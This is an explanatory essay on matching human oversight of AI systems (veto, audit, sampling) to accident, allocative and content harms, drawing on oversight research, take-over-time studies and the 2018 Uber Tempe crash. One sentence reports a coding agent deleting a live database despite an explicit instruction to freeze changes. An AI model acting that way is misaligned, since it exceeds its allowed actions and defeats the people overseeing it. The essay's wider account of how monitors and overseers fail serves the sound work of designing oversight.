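# Matching the form of human oversight to the kind of harm an AI system causes

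## What are the three harms and the three forms of oversight?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people with the authority to change what the system does supervise it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns someone, the overseer, to watch the system and step in. The oversight works to the extent that it makes harm rarer or less severe. Overseers do very different jobs. Some can stop a single action as it happens, some test thousands of decisions together for unfair patterns, and others read a selection of what a system puts out. At first sight, each job seems to suit a different harm, with the veto for accidents, the statistical test for unfair allocation and the sample for harmful content.

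### Accident, allocative and content harm

Take a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus, a tool that scores loan applications for a bank, and a chatbot open to the public.

The shuttle may fail to detect a cyclist and hit her. This is accident harm, meaning injury, damage or loss that a system's action causes, usually traceable to one event. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. In a case like this, an investigator can identify where the failure happened and, nearly to the second, when.

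The loan tool can do harm without any such moment. Suppose it refuses women more often than men who are equally likely to repay. Each refusal may look defensible on its own, but the wrong lies in how refusals are distributed between women and men. This is allocative harm, the unfair distribution of goods or opportunities such as jobs, loans or benefits. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) credits the first discussion of it in machine learning to Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, who in 2017 distinguished it from representational harm, the harm a system does by the way it depicts a social group. Crawford brought the distinction to a wider audience that year in her talk *The Trouble with Bias*. According to the talk's abstract, people often discover bias only after a system has been producing unfair results.

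The chatbot causes harm through what people read, such as dangerous medical advice. This is content harm, the harm that a system's output does to the people who see it. It includes harm from material that an automated filter should have stopped but let through.

Content harm overlaps with representational harm, but the two are distinct. According to *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), representational harms concern the standing of a group, and so affect all its members rather than specific individuals. A chatbot that gives one user a lethal dose of a common painkiller causes content harm without changing any group's standing. An image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men lowers the standing of women, though no single picture is objectionable. Sometimes one output causes both harms. EDPS describes an inspection report on Babylon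 Health, whose symptom checker served patients of Britain's National Health Service: the chatbot had suggested that a woman with a breast lump might be experiencing "hysteria", an answer that endangers the patient and repeats an old slur on women.

The overlap matters because representational harm does not fit only one form of oversight in the proposed match. Katzman and colleagues found that researchers measure it in several ways. One is to look for particular outputs that are wrong in themselves, such as an offensive tag on a photograph, and a person checking a sample could do that. Another is to compare distributions. Some image taggers tend to label men by profession and women by appearance. Every one of those labels may be accurate, so finding the pattern requires comparing many images through something like an audit.

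Another complication is that a reviewer sees the output, not the harm. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) draw on the philosophy of language to distinguish what a system does in producing a sentence from the sentence's effects in the world. Someone reading chatbot transcripts must guess at those effects, which can differ from one reader to the next, whereas a collision leaves much less to guess.

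### Veto, audit and sample

What separates the forms of oversight is what the overseer sees, at what point, and what she can still change.

| Form | What the overseer sees | When | What the overseer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time veto | A single action or decision | Before its harm occurs | That action |
| Statistical audit | Records of many decisions, sorted by group | After a run of decisions, or in a trial before launch | The system, its thresholds or its use |
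| Sampling review | Individual outputs, from a selected part of the total | Usually after people have seen them | The outputs she finds, and the rules or filters behind the rest |

An attendant who can pull the shuttle's emergency brake has a real-time veto. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that a veto is real-time if a person can intervene before the output takes effect, however much time passes. A bank that holds its loan decisions overnight and releases them once a clerk has looked at them also gives the clerk a real-time veto.

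*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) illustrates the statistical audit with an invented case. An AI agent services loans and proposes freezing some accounts or sending them to collection, and a human reviews about three hundred of its proposals a day. The agent has no field for gender but infers it, largely from names. In a log of 6,000 accounts, it proposed adverse action on 36.9% of those it took to be women's and 31.2% of those it took to be men's. This gap alone doesn't establish bias, since the groups may differ in risk, so the auditor sorts the accounts into ten bands by risk score and compares women with men inside each band. The gap within bands averages 6.0 percentage points. Darapaneni and colleagues built the bias into the example, so it demonstrates the method but isn't evidence about actual lenders.

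Sampling review is used both to estimate how common harm is and to find faults, and these purposes conflict somewhat. A moderator who reads 500 of yesterday's conversations, drawn at random, can estimate what share of that day's conversations were harmful. If she instead reads the 500 that users complained about, she will probably find more faults but learn much less about that share.

People in the field more often speak of a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "over the loop", but these labels correspond poorly to the forms described here. Darapaneni and colleagues use "in" for a person who approves each decision, "on" for one who monitors and handles exceptions, and "over" for one who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Baum and Laux use only "in" and "on", and distinguish them by the person's causal role. A human is in the loop if the process yields no decision without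 her contribution, and on the loop if it runs without her but she can redirect it. A system that waits for approval therefore has a human in the loop, and one that allows a few seconds to object before it proceeds has a human on the loop, though both give that person a real-time veto. Baum and Laux also count periodic reviews of logs as on the loop, calling them an "asynchronous" kind of oversight that corrects future behaviour but doesn't change decisions already made.

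The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance from Singapore's data protection regulator (PDPC), treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms for a supervisor who can take control. It also describes the ride-hailing company Grab as having a human "out of the loop". Grab makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute and continuously reviews its allocation model. Reviewing an automated system in the aggregate is therefore "over the loop" for Darapaneni and colleagues, "on the loop" for Baum and Laux, and "out of the loop" for PDPC. These labels are used too inconsistently to support an argument about which oversight suits which harm.

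### What an overseer needs

Putting a person in one of these positions does not make her effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take reducing risk as the aim and identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

The overseer needs the power to change the situation, such as a working stop button. She needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help. She also needs self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep her mind on it. The oversight then fails through no fault of hers. Lastly, she needs fitting intentions. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software, and overrides it when it ranks people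 of colour highly, may have the power, knowledge and self-control but lacks fitting intentions.

Sterz and colleagues summarize this as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions", because on their account power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. It follows that an overseer who lacks the power or the knowledge to prevent a failure is not responsible for it, whatever her job title. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls such an overseer a "liability sponge", a phrase it cites from the legal scholar Fink.

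Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting, but their conditions show what a match between oversight and harm would have to get right. A loan officer who can overturn any score has plenty of power, but she may not be able to tell from the file on her desk that the tool treats women worse. An auditor with a year of records can know this but has no power over refusals that went out months ago. The chatbot's reviewer may recognise a dangerous answer on sight, but she cannot read every answer.

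Knowledge and self-control are both vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to turn one's attention to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit that psychologists call "learned carelessness". EDPS reports a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested scores from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and novice readers. An overseer with this bias may still sign off on every case, but Baum and Laux hold that someone who clicks "approve" every time without judgement is in the loop without overseeing anything. People also make the opposite error, trusting their own judgement too much and overriding correct outputs.

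### Misses and false alarms

Even an alert and well-informed overseer can miss a fault or flag a sound case as faulty. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose to analyse her work with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. The theory separates a person's sensitivity (how well she can tell faulty cases from sound ones) from her response bias (how readily she reports a fault given the same evidence).

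Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are faulty. The base rate, the share of all cases that are faulty, is 1%. A reviewer has a catch rate of 80%, meaning she detects 80% of the faulty outputs, and she wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. She finds 8 faults and misses 2, and she raises 99 false alarms among the 990 sound outputs. Only 8 of her 107 flags, or about one in thirteen, are right.

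The low base rate explains this more than the reviewer's skill does. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were faulty, she would make 160 correct flags and 80 false ones with the same skill, so two-thirds of her flags would be right. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is also very small.

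She could raise fewer false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before she flags anything, but she would miss more faults. To quantify this trade-off, the textbook version of the theory assumes that the evidence of a fault follows a bell curve for sound outputs and a second, equally wide curve with a higher average for faulty ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, *d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For this reviewer, *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. If *d′* stays the same and she demands enough evidence to wrongly flag only 2% of sound outputs, she will catch about 53% of the faults, or some 5 of the 10, and raise 20 false alarms. If she insists on catching 95% of the faults, she will wrongly flag about 313 sound outputs. Telling her to be more careful mostly trades one kind of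 error for the other. She needs better evidence or better training to reduce both.

The right point on the curve depends on the harm. A needless stop delays the shuttle's passengers by a minute, while missing a cyclist may kill someone, so the attendant has reason to brake on weak evidence. For the loan tool, someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Langer and colleagues point out that detecting unfairness requires this choice, since without a standard nobody can say which outputs are faults. A catch rate for allocative harm therefore always depends on the standard chosen, unlike a catch rate for collisions.

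### Where the match comes from

The three-way match is a hypothesis drawn from several literatures. No author seems to have stated all of it, but parts have been published. For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises organisations to let a person assume control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight, and links real-time oversight to agents whose actions are irreversible. Gaube and colleagues, who divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers, give group fairness as an example of what to monitor across many decisions rather than one at a time. Sampling for harmful content comes more from online platforms, which carry more posts than anyone could read.

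The closest thing to a full scheme is a table by Darapaneni and colleagues that assigns a form of oversight to each setting. It differs from the match in two places. They recommend individual human approval for bail, diagnosis and credit above a certain value, while the match would send credit to an auditor. They also assign content moderation to a person who monitors and handles exceptions, while the match would assign it to one who reads a sample. They sort decisions by their stakes. PDPC similarly grades human involvement by the probability and severity of harm, and mentions whether the harm is physical or intangible only in a footnote. This approach has some merit. Someone who is refused a large loan has an interest in having a person read her file, whatever the totals for her group, and a rule based only on the kind of harm would give that interest no weight.

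## Which features of a harm decide how people can catch it?

Behind the match lies an argument that nobody seems to have written out in full. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A form of oversight can catch a fault only if the fault is visible in what the overseer sees.
2. She must see it before the intervention window closes, or someone must be able to repair the harm afterwards. The intervention window is the time between the first sign of a fault and the moment when nobody can prevent its harm any more.
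3. Skilled human attention is scarce.
4. Harms differ in how visible their faults are, how long their windows last and how far anyone can repair the damage.
5. So the best form of oversight differs from harm to harm.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls the ability to detect failures the "sine qua non" of all oversight. It adds that human reviewers miss mistakes either because they slip or because they lack the understanding to find that type of failure. Further review helps with slips but not with a lack of understanding. If a bank has a second clerk check each loan file, it will catch more typing errors. But if no single file can show that the bank's AI tool treats women worse, the second clerk will miss that too.

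The argument depends on attention being scarce. An organisation with unlimited reviewers could run a veto, an audit and a sample on everything and would never have to choose among them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this scarcity as a fact about AI agents, since people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them.

The step to the conclusion is less secure. Even if harms differ in all these respects, the differences might be so small that one form of oversight is best for every harm. The differences also have to depend on the kind of harm. If accidents differ from each other as much as they differ from unfair refusals, knowing that a harm is an accident helps little in choosing how to oversee it.

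### Five features

Some faults are visible in a single case. A reviewer who reads a chatbot's answer about painkillers can tell from that answer alone that the dose is lethal. Other harms appear only across many cases. PDPC points out that if enough investors follow the same algorithm, they may trade as a herd and make the whole market more volatile. A reviewer who read the algorithm's stock tips one at a time couldn't find this problem, because each tip may be sound for the investor who gets it. Catching a fault also depends on whether the reviewer understands what they are looking at. Manheim and Homewood argue that watching a language model edit a complex program in real time is not meaningful oversight, because even the program's own developers often don't understand what a change will do.

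Catching a harm depends partly on having enough time to intervene. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for AI models that write, defend and attack software, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. A team can hold a change to its login code until someone has spent an hour reviewing it. A car's fuel-injection controller, an example from Manheim and Homewood, acts too quickly for anyone to follow. When there is too little time for review, Ghanem has an accountable person define in advance an "action envelope", a class of actions the machine may take without asking, and set its limits. For example, a security system might block a suspicious source by itself, provided the block expires automatically.

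If an action can be reversed, an overseer can still correct an error after it happens. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily reschedule them after an error, with one that sends emails to outsiders. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), reversibility is a property of the action and doesn't depend on who authorises it, so a manager's signature doesn't make a sent email any easier to recall. But it does depend on how hard the action is to undo in practice, and engineers can make that easier. Ghanem recounts how a coding agent deleted a live database in 2025 despite an explicit instruction to freeze changes, and how the data was restored from a snapshot.

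Repair still requires someone to notice the fault in time. Banks can reverse some fraudulent transfers because they catch them early enough. A bank that discovers a year later that its loan tool was biased can reopen the applications, but it can't get a rejected applicant the house she would have bought.

The base rate of a harm and the volume of decisions determine how thinly reviewers must spread their attention. According to IMDA, Bank of Singapore has AI agents draft memos on the sources of its clients' wealth, and staff validate the drafts. Grab makes 5,000 trip allocations a minute, which is too many for people to check individually. At ten seconds each, the checks would take more than 800 people working without a break.

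Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple metric for such cases, the product of coverage, detection and remediation. If a sampler reads 5% of outputs, recognises 90% of the faults in them and fixes every fault she finds, she deals with 4.5% of all faults. A tired approver who looks at everything but notices only a fifth of the faults deals with 20%. Ghanem nevertheless hypothesises, without an experiment of his own, that sampling will deal with more faults when volume is high and actions stay within set limits, because people who approve one action after another stop checking. On the figures above, this holds only if the approver's catch rate falls below 4.5%, or if each fault the sampler finds leads to a fix for many others like it. The latter is plausible for software that repeats its mistakes, but much less so for faults that each have their own cause. In any case, sampling is unlikely to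 catch very rare faults. If one output in a million is faulty, a random sample of 500 has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a fault.

The last feature is whether there is a correct answer to compare the AI's output with. Gaube and colleagues work through the example of an AI tool that reads a head scan for bleeding. A senior radiologist or a later scan can usually settle whether the tool was right. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, trains users to expect that its agents may misjudge people with unusual careers. If a recruiter rejects such a candidate on an agent's advice, nobody learns how well the candidate would have done the job.

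A second opinion can stand in for the correct answer, but only to the extent that it errs on different cases. Ghanem takes a formula for this from older work on software reliability. Let *b* be the chance that the system makes an error on a given case, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses it. If the two judge independently once the case is given, the share of all cases in which an error slips through is

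*E*[*b*] × *E*[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

the product of the two average rates plus their covariance, which is positive when both find the same cases hard. Say the system errs on 10% of cases and the reviewer misses 20% of errors on average over cases. Without any covariance, 2% of cases would slip through. Now let half the cases be hard, with the system erring on 18% of them and the reviewer missing 36%, against 2% and 4% for the easy half. The averages are the same, but about 3.3% slip through. A reviewer who sees the system's verdict before she forms her own view makes this worse, since she tends to adopt its assumptions.

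Ghanem also considers whether an adversary can shape the system's inputs, which these five features leave out. An attacker chooses which cases fail, so last month's base rate may be a poor guide to this month's.

### Three harms against three forms

The features give a reason for each pairing of harm and oversight, including the ones that the match rejects.

| | Real-time veto | Statistical audit | Sampling review |
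|---|---|---|---|
| Accident harm | Works if the danger shows while a person still has time to act; fails if the system moves faster than she can | Comes too late for the first victims, but can find causes that recur, such as a junction where the shuttle brakes late | Mostly fails, because accidents are rare and a random sample will seldom contain one; recordings of near misses are more useful |
| Allocative harm | Mostly fails, because one file doesn't show a gap between groups; can still correct a plain mistake about one applicant | Works if there are enough records and they show who belongs to which group; comes too late for some applicants | Fails if the reviewer judges each file alone; turns into a small audit if she sorts a large random sample by group |
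| Content harm | Works where outputs are few and can wait; fails for a public chatbot, which produces more than anyone can read in time | Finds patterns, such as image searches that show doctors as men; cannot judge meaning unless someone labels the outputs first | Works if a reader can recognise the fault and the fault recurs, so that one find leads to a wider fix; comes too late for people who have already seen it |

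The matched cells are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Each works only under a condition, and the condition for the veto is demanding because it depends on how fast a person can notice a danger and react. Several of the rejected cells are also useful.

### Matching by severity instead

A rival principle is to set the amount of review by how much is at stake. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) rate an AI system on its influence, meaning how much weight its output carries relative to other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. Consequence includes how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, and whether anyone could detect the error before it causes harm. They combine these ratings in a matrix to get a risk level. At the highest level, a person makes the decision and the system only advises. At the middle level, a person approves each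 output before it takes effect. At the lowest level, the system runs by itself while someone watches for anomalies.

Kandikatla and Radeljić rate the influence of a system that books patients' appointments as medium and the consequence of an error as low, so a person need only monitor it. Matching oversight to the features of the harm leads to the same answer, because a double booking shows up in the calendar, staff can move it, and approving every appointment would take up time for little gain.

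The two principles lead to different oversight for loans. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate both influence and consequence as high, so they have a loan officer decide every case, while matching oversight to the kind of harm would assign loans to an auditor. The officer can take account of a recent job change or a temporary hardship, which totals by group would hide. But Kandikatla and Radeljić also expect her to pause the tool if it turns out to be systematically biased, and they don't explain how she would find that out from individual files. Their way of scoring risk may even add to the problem, because a fault that is hard to detect presumably raises the risk level and so leads to more case-by-case review, which is of little use if the fault doesn't show in any one case.

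Collision avoidance is awkward for both principles. Kandikatla and Radeljić would have a person confirm such manoeuvres or hold strict authority over them, because lives are at stake, but PDPC calls a human in the loop impractical for driverless vehicles. A car with one second to brake cannot wait for a person's permission. Giving a person a veto over every accident risk, just because it is an accident risk, would be the same mistake, since some accidents leave no time to use it.

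The severity of a harm is a good guide to how much oversight it warrants, but a poor guide to which form that oversight should take. Some official schemes decide both together. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns an impact level to government projects that automate decisions. The levels differ in how reversible the effects are and how long they last, and a project's level determines which safeguards it needs.

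### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood draw a distinction that seems to support matching oversight to the kind of harm. They use "control" for operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that aim to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place afterwards or consists of policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, remedy them or give people incentives to avoid them. (They call both together "supervision", which is closer to what most authors mean by oversight.) The shuttle's emergency brake is control, and a yearly comparison of loan refusals is oversight. Manheim and Homewood note that oversight can prevent harm only through some control. For example, a monitor that flags an odd payment prevents no harm unless someone can block the payment.

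This supports the argument where harm is irreversible. Review after a fatal crash may save later passengers, but only control could have saved the victim. The distinction between review and control doesn't help anyone choose between an audit and a sample, since both usually come after the fact. It also doesn't show that control requires a person with a veto, because engineers control fuel injection with limits they build in beforehand.

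Whether a check counts as control or oversight also depends partly on how one describes the system. Manheim and Homewood imagine an automated factory line where people inspect the products and reject the bad ones. A manager can describe the inspectors as separate oversight of the line, or treat line and inspectors as one system with a human in the loop, which makes the inspection control. The inspectors do the same work either way. The customer needs them to catch a faulty product before it leaves the building, and whether they can depends on the intervention window. Manheim and Homewood don't assign one method to each harm. They want developers to specify the speed, severity and detectability of failure for every combination of risk and method, and they expect methods to overlap in most systems.

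### Are the harm labels idle?

If a harm's features determine which oversight works, an organisation could score each action on those features without asking what kind of harm it threatens. Ghanem's framework does roughly this, setting how much autonomy is allowed for each action by its consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and exposure to adversaries. For example, a model defending a network may rank alerts unsupervised, but it needs a person's approval to cut off a production machine unless there is a tested way to restore the machine automatically.

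Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, did something similar when it gave its internal IT requests to an AI agent. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, including failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Mistakes in all three groups would mostly cause the same kind of harm, damage or disruption to the company's own systems, yet Dayos oversees each group differently. The case study gives no error rates, so it is evidence that a company can sort requests this way, but not that doing so catches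 more mistakes.

The objection largely holds for accidents and content harm. People may have milliseconds or days to catch an accident. A doctor can read a hospital's printed leaflet before it goes out, but there usually isn't time for that with a chatbot's answer. In these cases the label is only a first guess, useful until someone has examined the harm's features.

Allocative harm, by contrast, almost by definition won't show in a single file, unless the file gives something like the applicant's sex as the reason for refusal. Schemes like those of Ghanem and Dayos also score features one action, or one type of action, at a time. Suppose the Dayos agent refused access requests from older employees more often than from younger ones. Each refusal would count as minor and reversible, and none of the three scoring questions would reveal the pattern. Someone looking for allocative harm would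 at least have a reason to count the refusals by age.

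## When can a person with a veto stop an accident?

A person with a veto can stop an accident only if the time she needs to notice the danger, decide what to do and act is shorter than the intervention window *W*:

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *W*

For a car, the window closes before the collision, because brakes need distance to work. Suppose a car travels at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle that comes into view at distance *D*, and that its brakes can slow it at a rate *a*. Then

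*W* = *D*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*),

where *D*/*v* is the time to impact at constant speed and *v*/(2*a*) is the part of it that the driver must keep in reserve for braking. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), with hard braking of 7 m/s², the reserve is about 2 seconds. An obstacle that appears 100 metres ahead then leaves a window of 1.6 seconds, and one that appears 150 metres ahead leaves 3.4 seconds.

### How long drivers need

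Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean time from the alert or critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press was 2.72 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 76 metres in that time and needs another 55 metres to stop. An average driver must therefore get the first sign of a stationary obstacle at least 131 metres before reaching it.

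The averages ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds, depending on the situation. Within experiments, holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels another 37 metres. Drivers who had already taken over once were a second faster the next time. The mean was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent scenarios and 3.95 in the least urgent, so some of the slow responses probably came from drivers who saw no reason to hurry.

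2.72 seconds is probably too low for an overseer who has to spot the danger herself. In 486 of the 520 conditions, the car detected the problem and asked the driver to take over. Zhang and colleagues found that such a request saved about 0.6 seconds on average. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to a much larger reduction of 65%. Nearly all of the 129 studies used simulators, and they measured the time to the driver's first response, whether or not it was a good one.

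A design that allows only the average takeover time fails every driver who is slower than average. Earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues concluded that a fully distracted driver needs more than 7 seconds to take over successfully, and that 10 seconds seems adequate. A car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres in 10 seconds.

### Why watching wears out attention

In *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses chemical plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why people are so unreliable at noticing faults. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. People therefore can't watch for unlikely faults themselves, so an automatic alarm has to do it for them.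 Someone must then notice when the alarm fails, which is even rarer.

Bainbridge was sceptical of the obvious ways to keep operators alert. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the machine fail more often would keep operators alert, but they would stop trusting it.

Automation also makes people slower to decide and act. Manual skills fade without practice, so a person who takes over after months of watching may handle the controls like a beginner just when something unusual has gone wrong. She also lacks a feel for the current situation. According to Bainbridge, manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from her phone has only a second or two to understand what is happening on the road.

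Experiments with simulated cars support the worry about vigilance. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a test in which 60 licensed drivers had only to watch for other vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions or strayed into their lane. Even in the first 10 minutes they detected at best about 88% of the hazards, and accuracy fell by between 7 and 21 percent over the 40-minute drive. In an earlier 40-minute experiment, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants also reacted more slowly as time passed, and they found the watching demanding and distressing. The longer an overseer watches, the more dangers she misses and the less time she has to act on those she notices.

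*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, by Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, found a similar decline on real roads, where the risk of injury may make people less bored than in a simulator. People drove a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, with and without automation, while responding to a detection task. Their performance on the task fell more over time with the automation on than with it off.

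### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

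| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar, classifies her as a vehicle and predicts no conflict | Looks down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", discarding her earlier positions at each switch | Looks down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looks down |
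| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looks at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | – | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show, and she had spent about a third of the drive looking down.

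NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The road curved until 3.9 seconds before impact, so even a careful driver might not have looked towards the pedestrian before then. According to NTSB, braking hard within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. This estimate looks cautious because it seems to set aside the full 2.1 seconds that the car takes to stop, although a braking car covers only about half the distance in that time that it would at full speed.

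The average take-over time of 2.72 seconds falls inside the NTSB's range, so some attentive people would have been too late. But Uber's rules gave its operators a head start over the participants whose times Zhang and colleagues pooled. The rules told operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, while the participants started with their hands and feet off the controls.

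Uber's design made the window shorter than it had to be. The company delayed braking for one second because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. It relied on the operator to cover that second but didn't alert her when it began. If the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit after that second, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

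The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo later simulated how that system would have responded to 20 variants of the pedestrian's path. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 variants and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard car of the same model also avoided the collision or slowed considerably. This supports Bainbridge's rule that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs.

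The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, a term for much the same problem as learned carelessness. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about a predictable risk. Each uneventful trip probably made the next one more dangerous, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The operator herself had completed it 73 times in automated mode.

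Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the driver-facing cameras. On the first lap that evening, this operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. If she did that regularly, a supervisor who checked even a small sample of recordings would have had a good chance of seeing it. Sampling review can show whether the person with the veto is watching the road, though it is a poor way to catch a crash.

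### Crash rates when the driver is the overseer

The Tempe crash is a single case, with an unfinished system and a very inattentive operator. Ordinary drivers have supervised partial automation for years. It steers and keeps the car a set distance from the one ahead on the motorway, while the driver stays responsible. If a watchful human and a machine are safer together, cars with partial automation should crash less often than cars without it.

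Cicchino (2024) tested this in *Convenience or safety system?*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. She used police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022 to compare crash rates per mile for the same models with and without partial automation, adjusting for state, model year and the driver's age and sex. The cars were 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMW and Mini models.

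On motorways, Nissan Rogues with partial automation ran into the car ahead 26% less often than Rogues with only forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The difference was even larger, at 43%, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use partial automation, so something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of it. Headlights may help explain the difference in crashes where the car leaves its lane, because that difference was greatest in the dark and, according to IIHS (2024), the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good lights. BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs with only lane-departure prevention, a difference well within the range of chance.

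The study doesn't rule out a benefit from partial automation. Cicchino didn't know whether the automation was on when a car crashed, crash numbers were small, and these were early systems. But the same data showed a clear effect from emergency braking. Rogues with it had about half as many rear-end crashes on motorways as Rogues without it. With emergency braking, a person drives and a machine steps in at the last moment, whereas partial automation reverses these roles. The machine is better at stepping in because it doesn't get bored and can react in a fraction of a second.

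Two month-long studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology show drivers using their spare attention for other activities. In one, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo and ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than off, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted over 30% of the time throughout.

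In the other study, 14 people drove a Tesla for about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, its partial automation system. The car reminded them to pay attention when it didn't sense their hands on the wheel. By the fourth week, drivers triggered 26% more initial reminders per 1,000 miles than in the first week, but 64% fewer escalated to stronger warnings. They had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. They also looked away from the road more often around the alerts as the month went on. A company that counted only escalated warnings would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

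One possible remedy is to give the driver something to do. Ford and Nissan systems stay on when the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane, while General Motors and Tesla systems stop steering. IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners and showed them videos of a pickup truck with a trailer close to, or weaving across, the lane line. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) found that owners of systems that share the steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Each group included one brand that allows hands-free driving and one that doesn't, which makes the comparison fairer. But owners only reported what they would do, and buyers of different brands may differ in other ways. This kind of evidence does not yet show that shared steering shortens the time a driver needs to take over.

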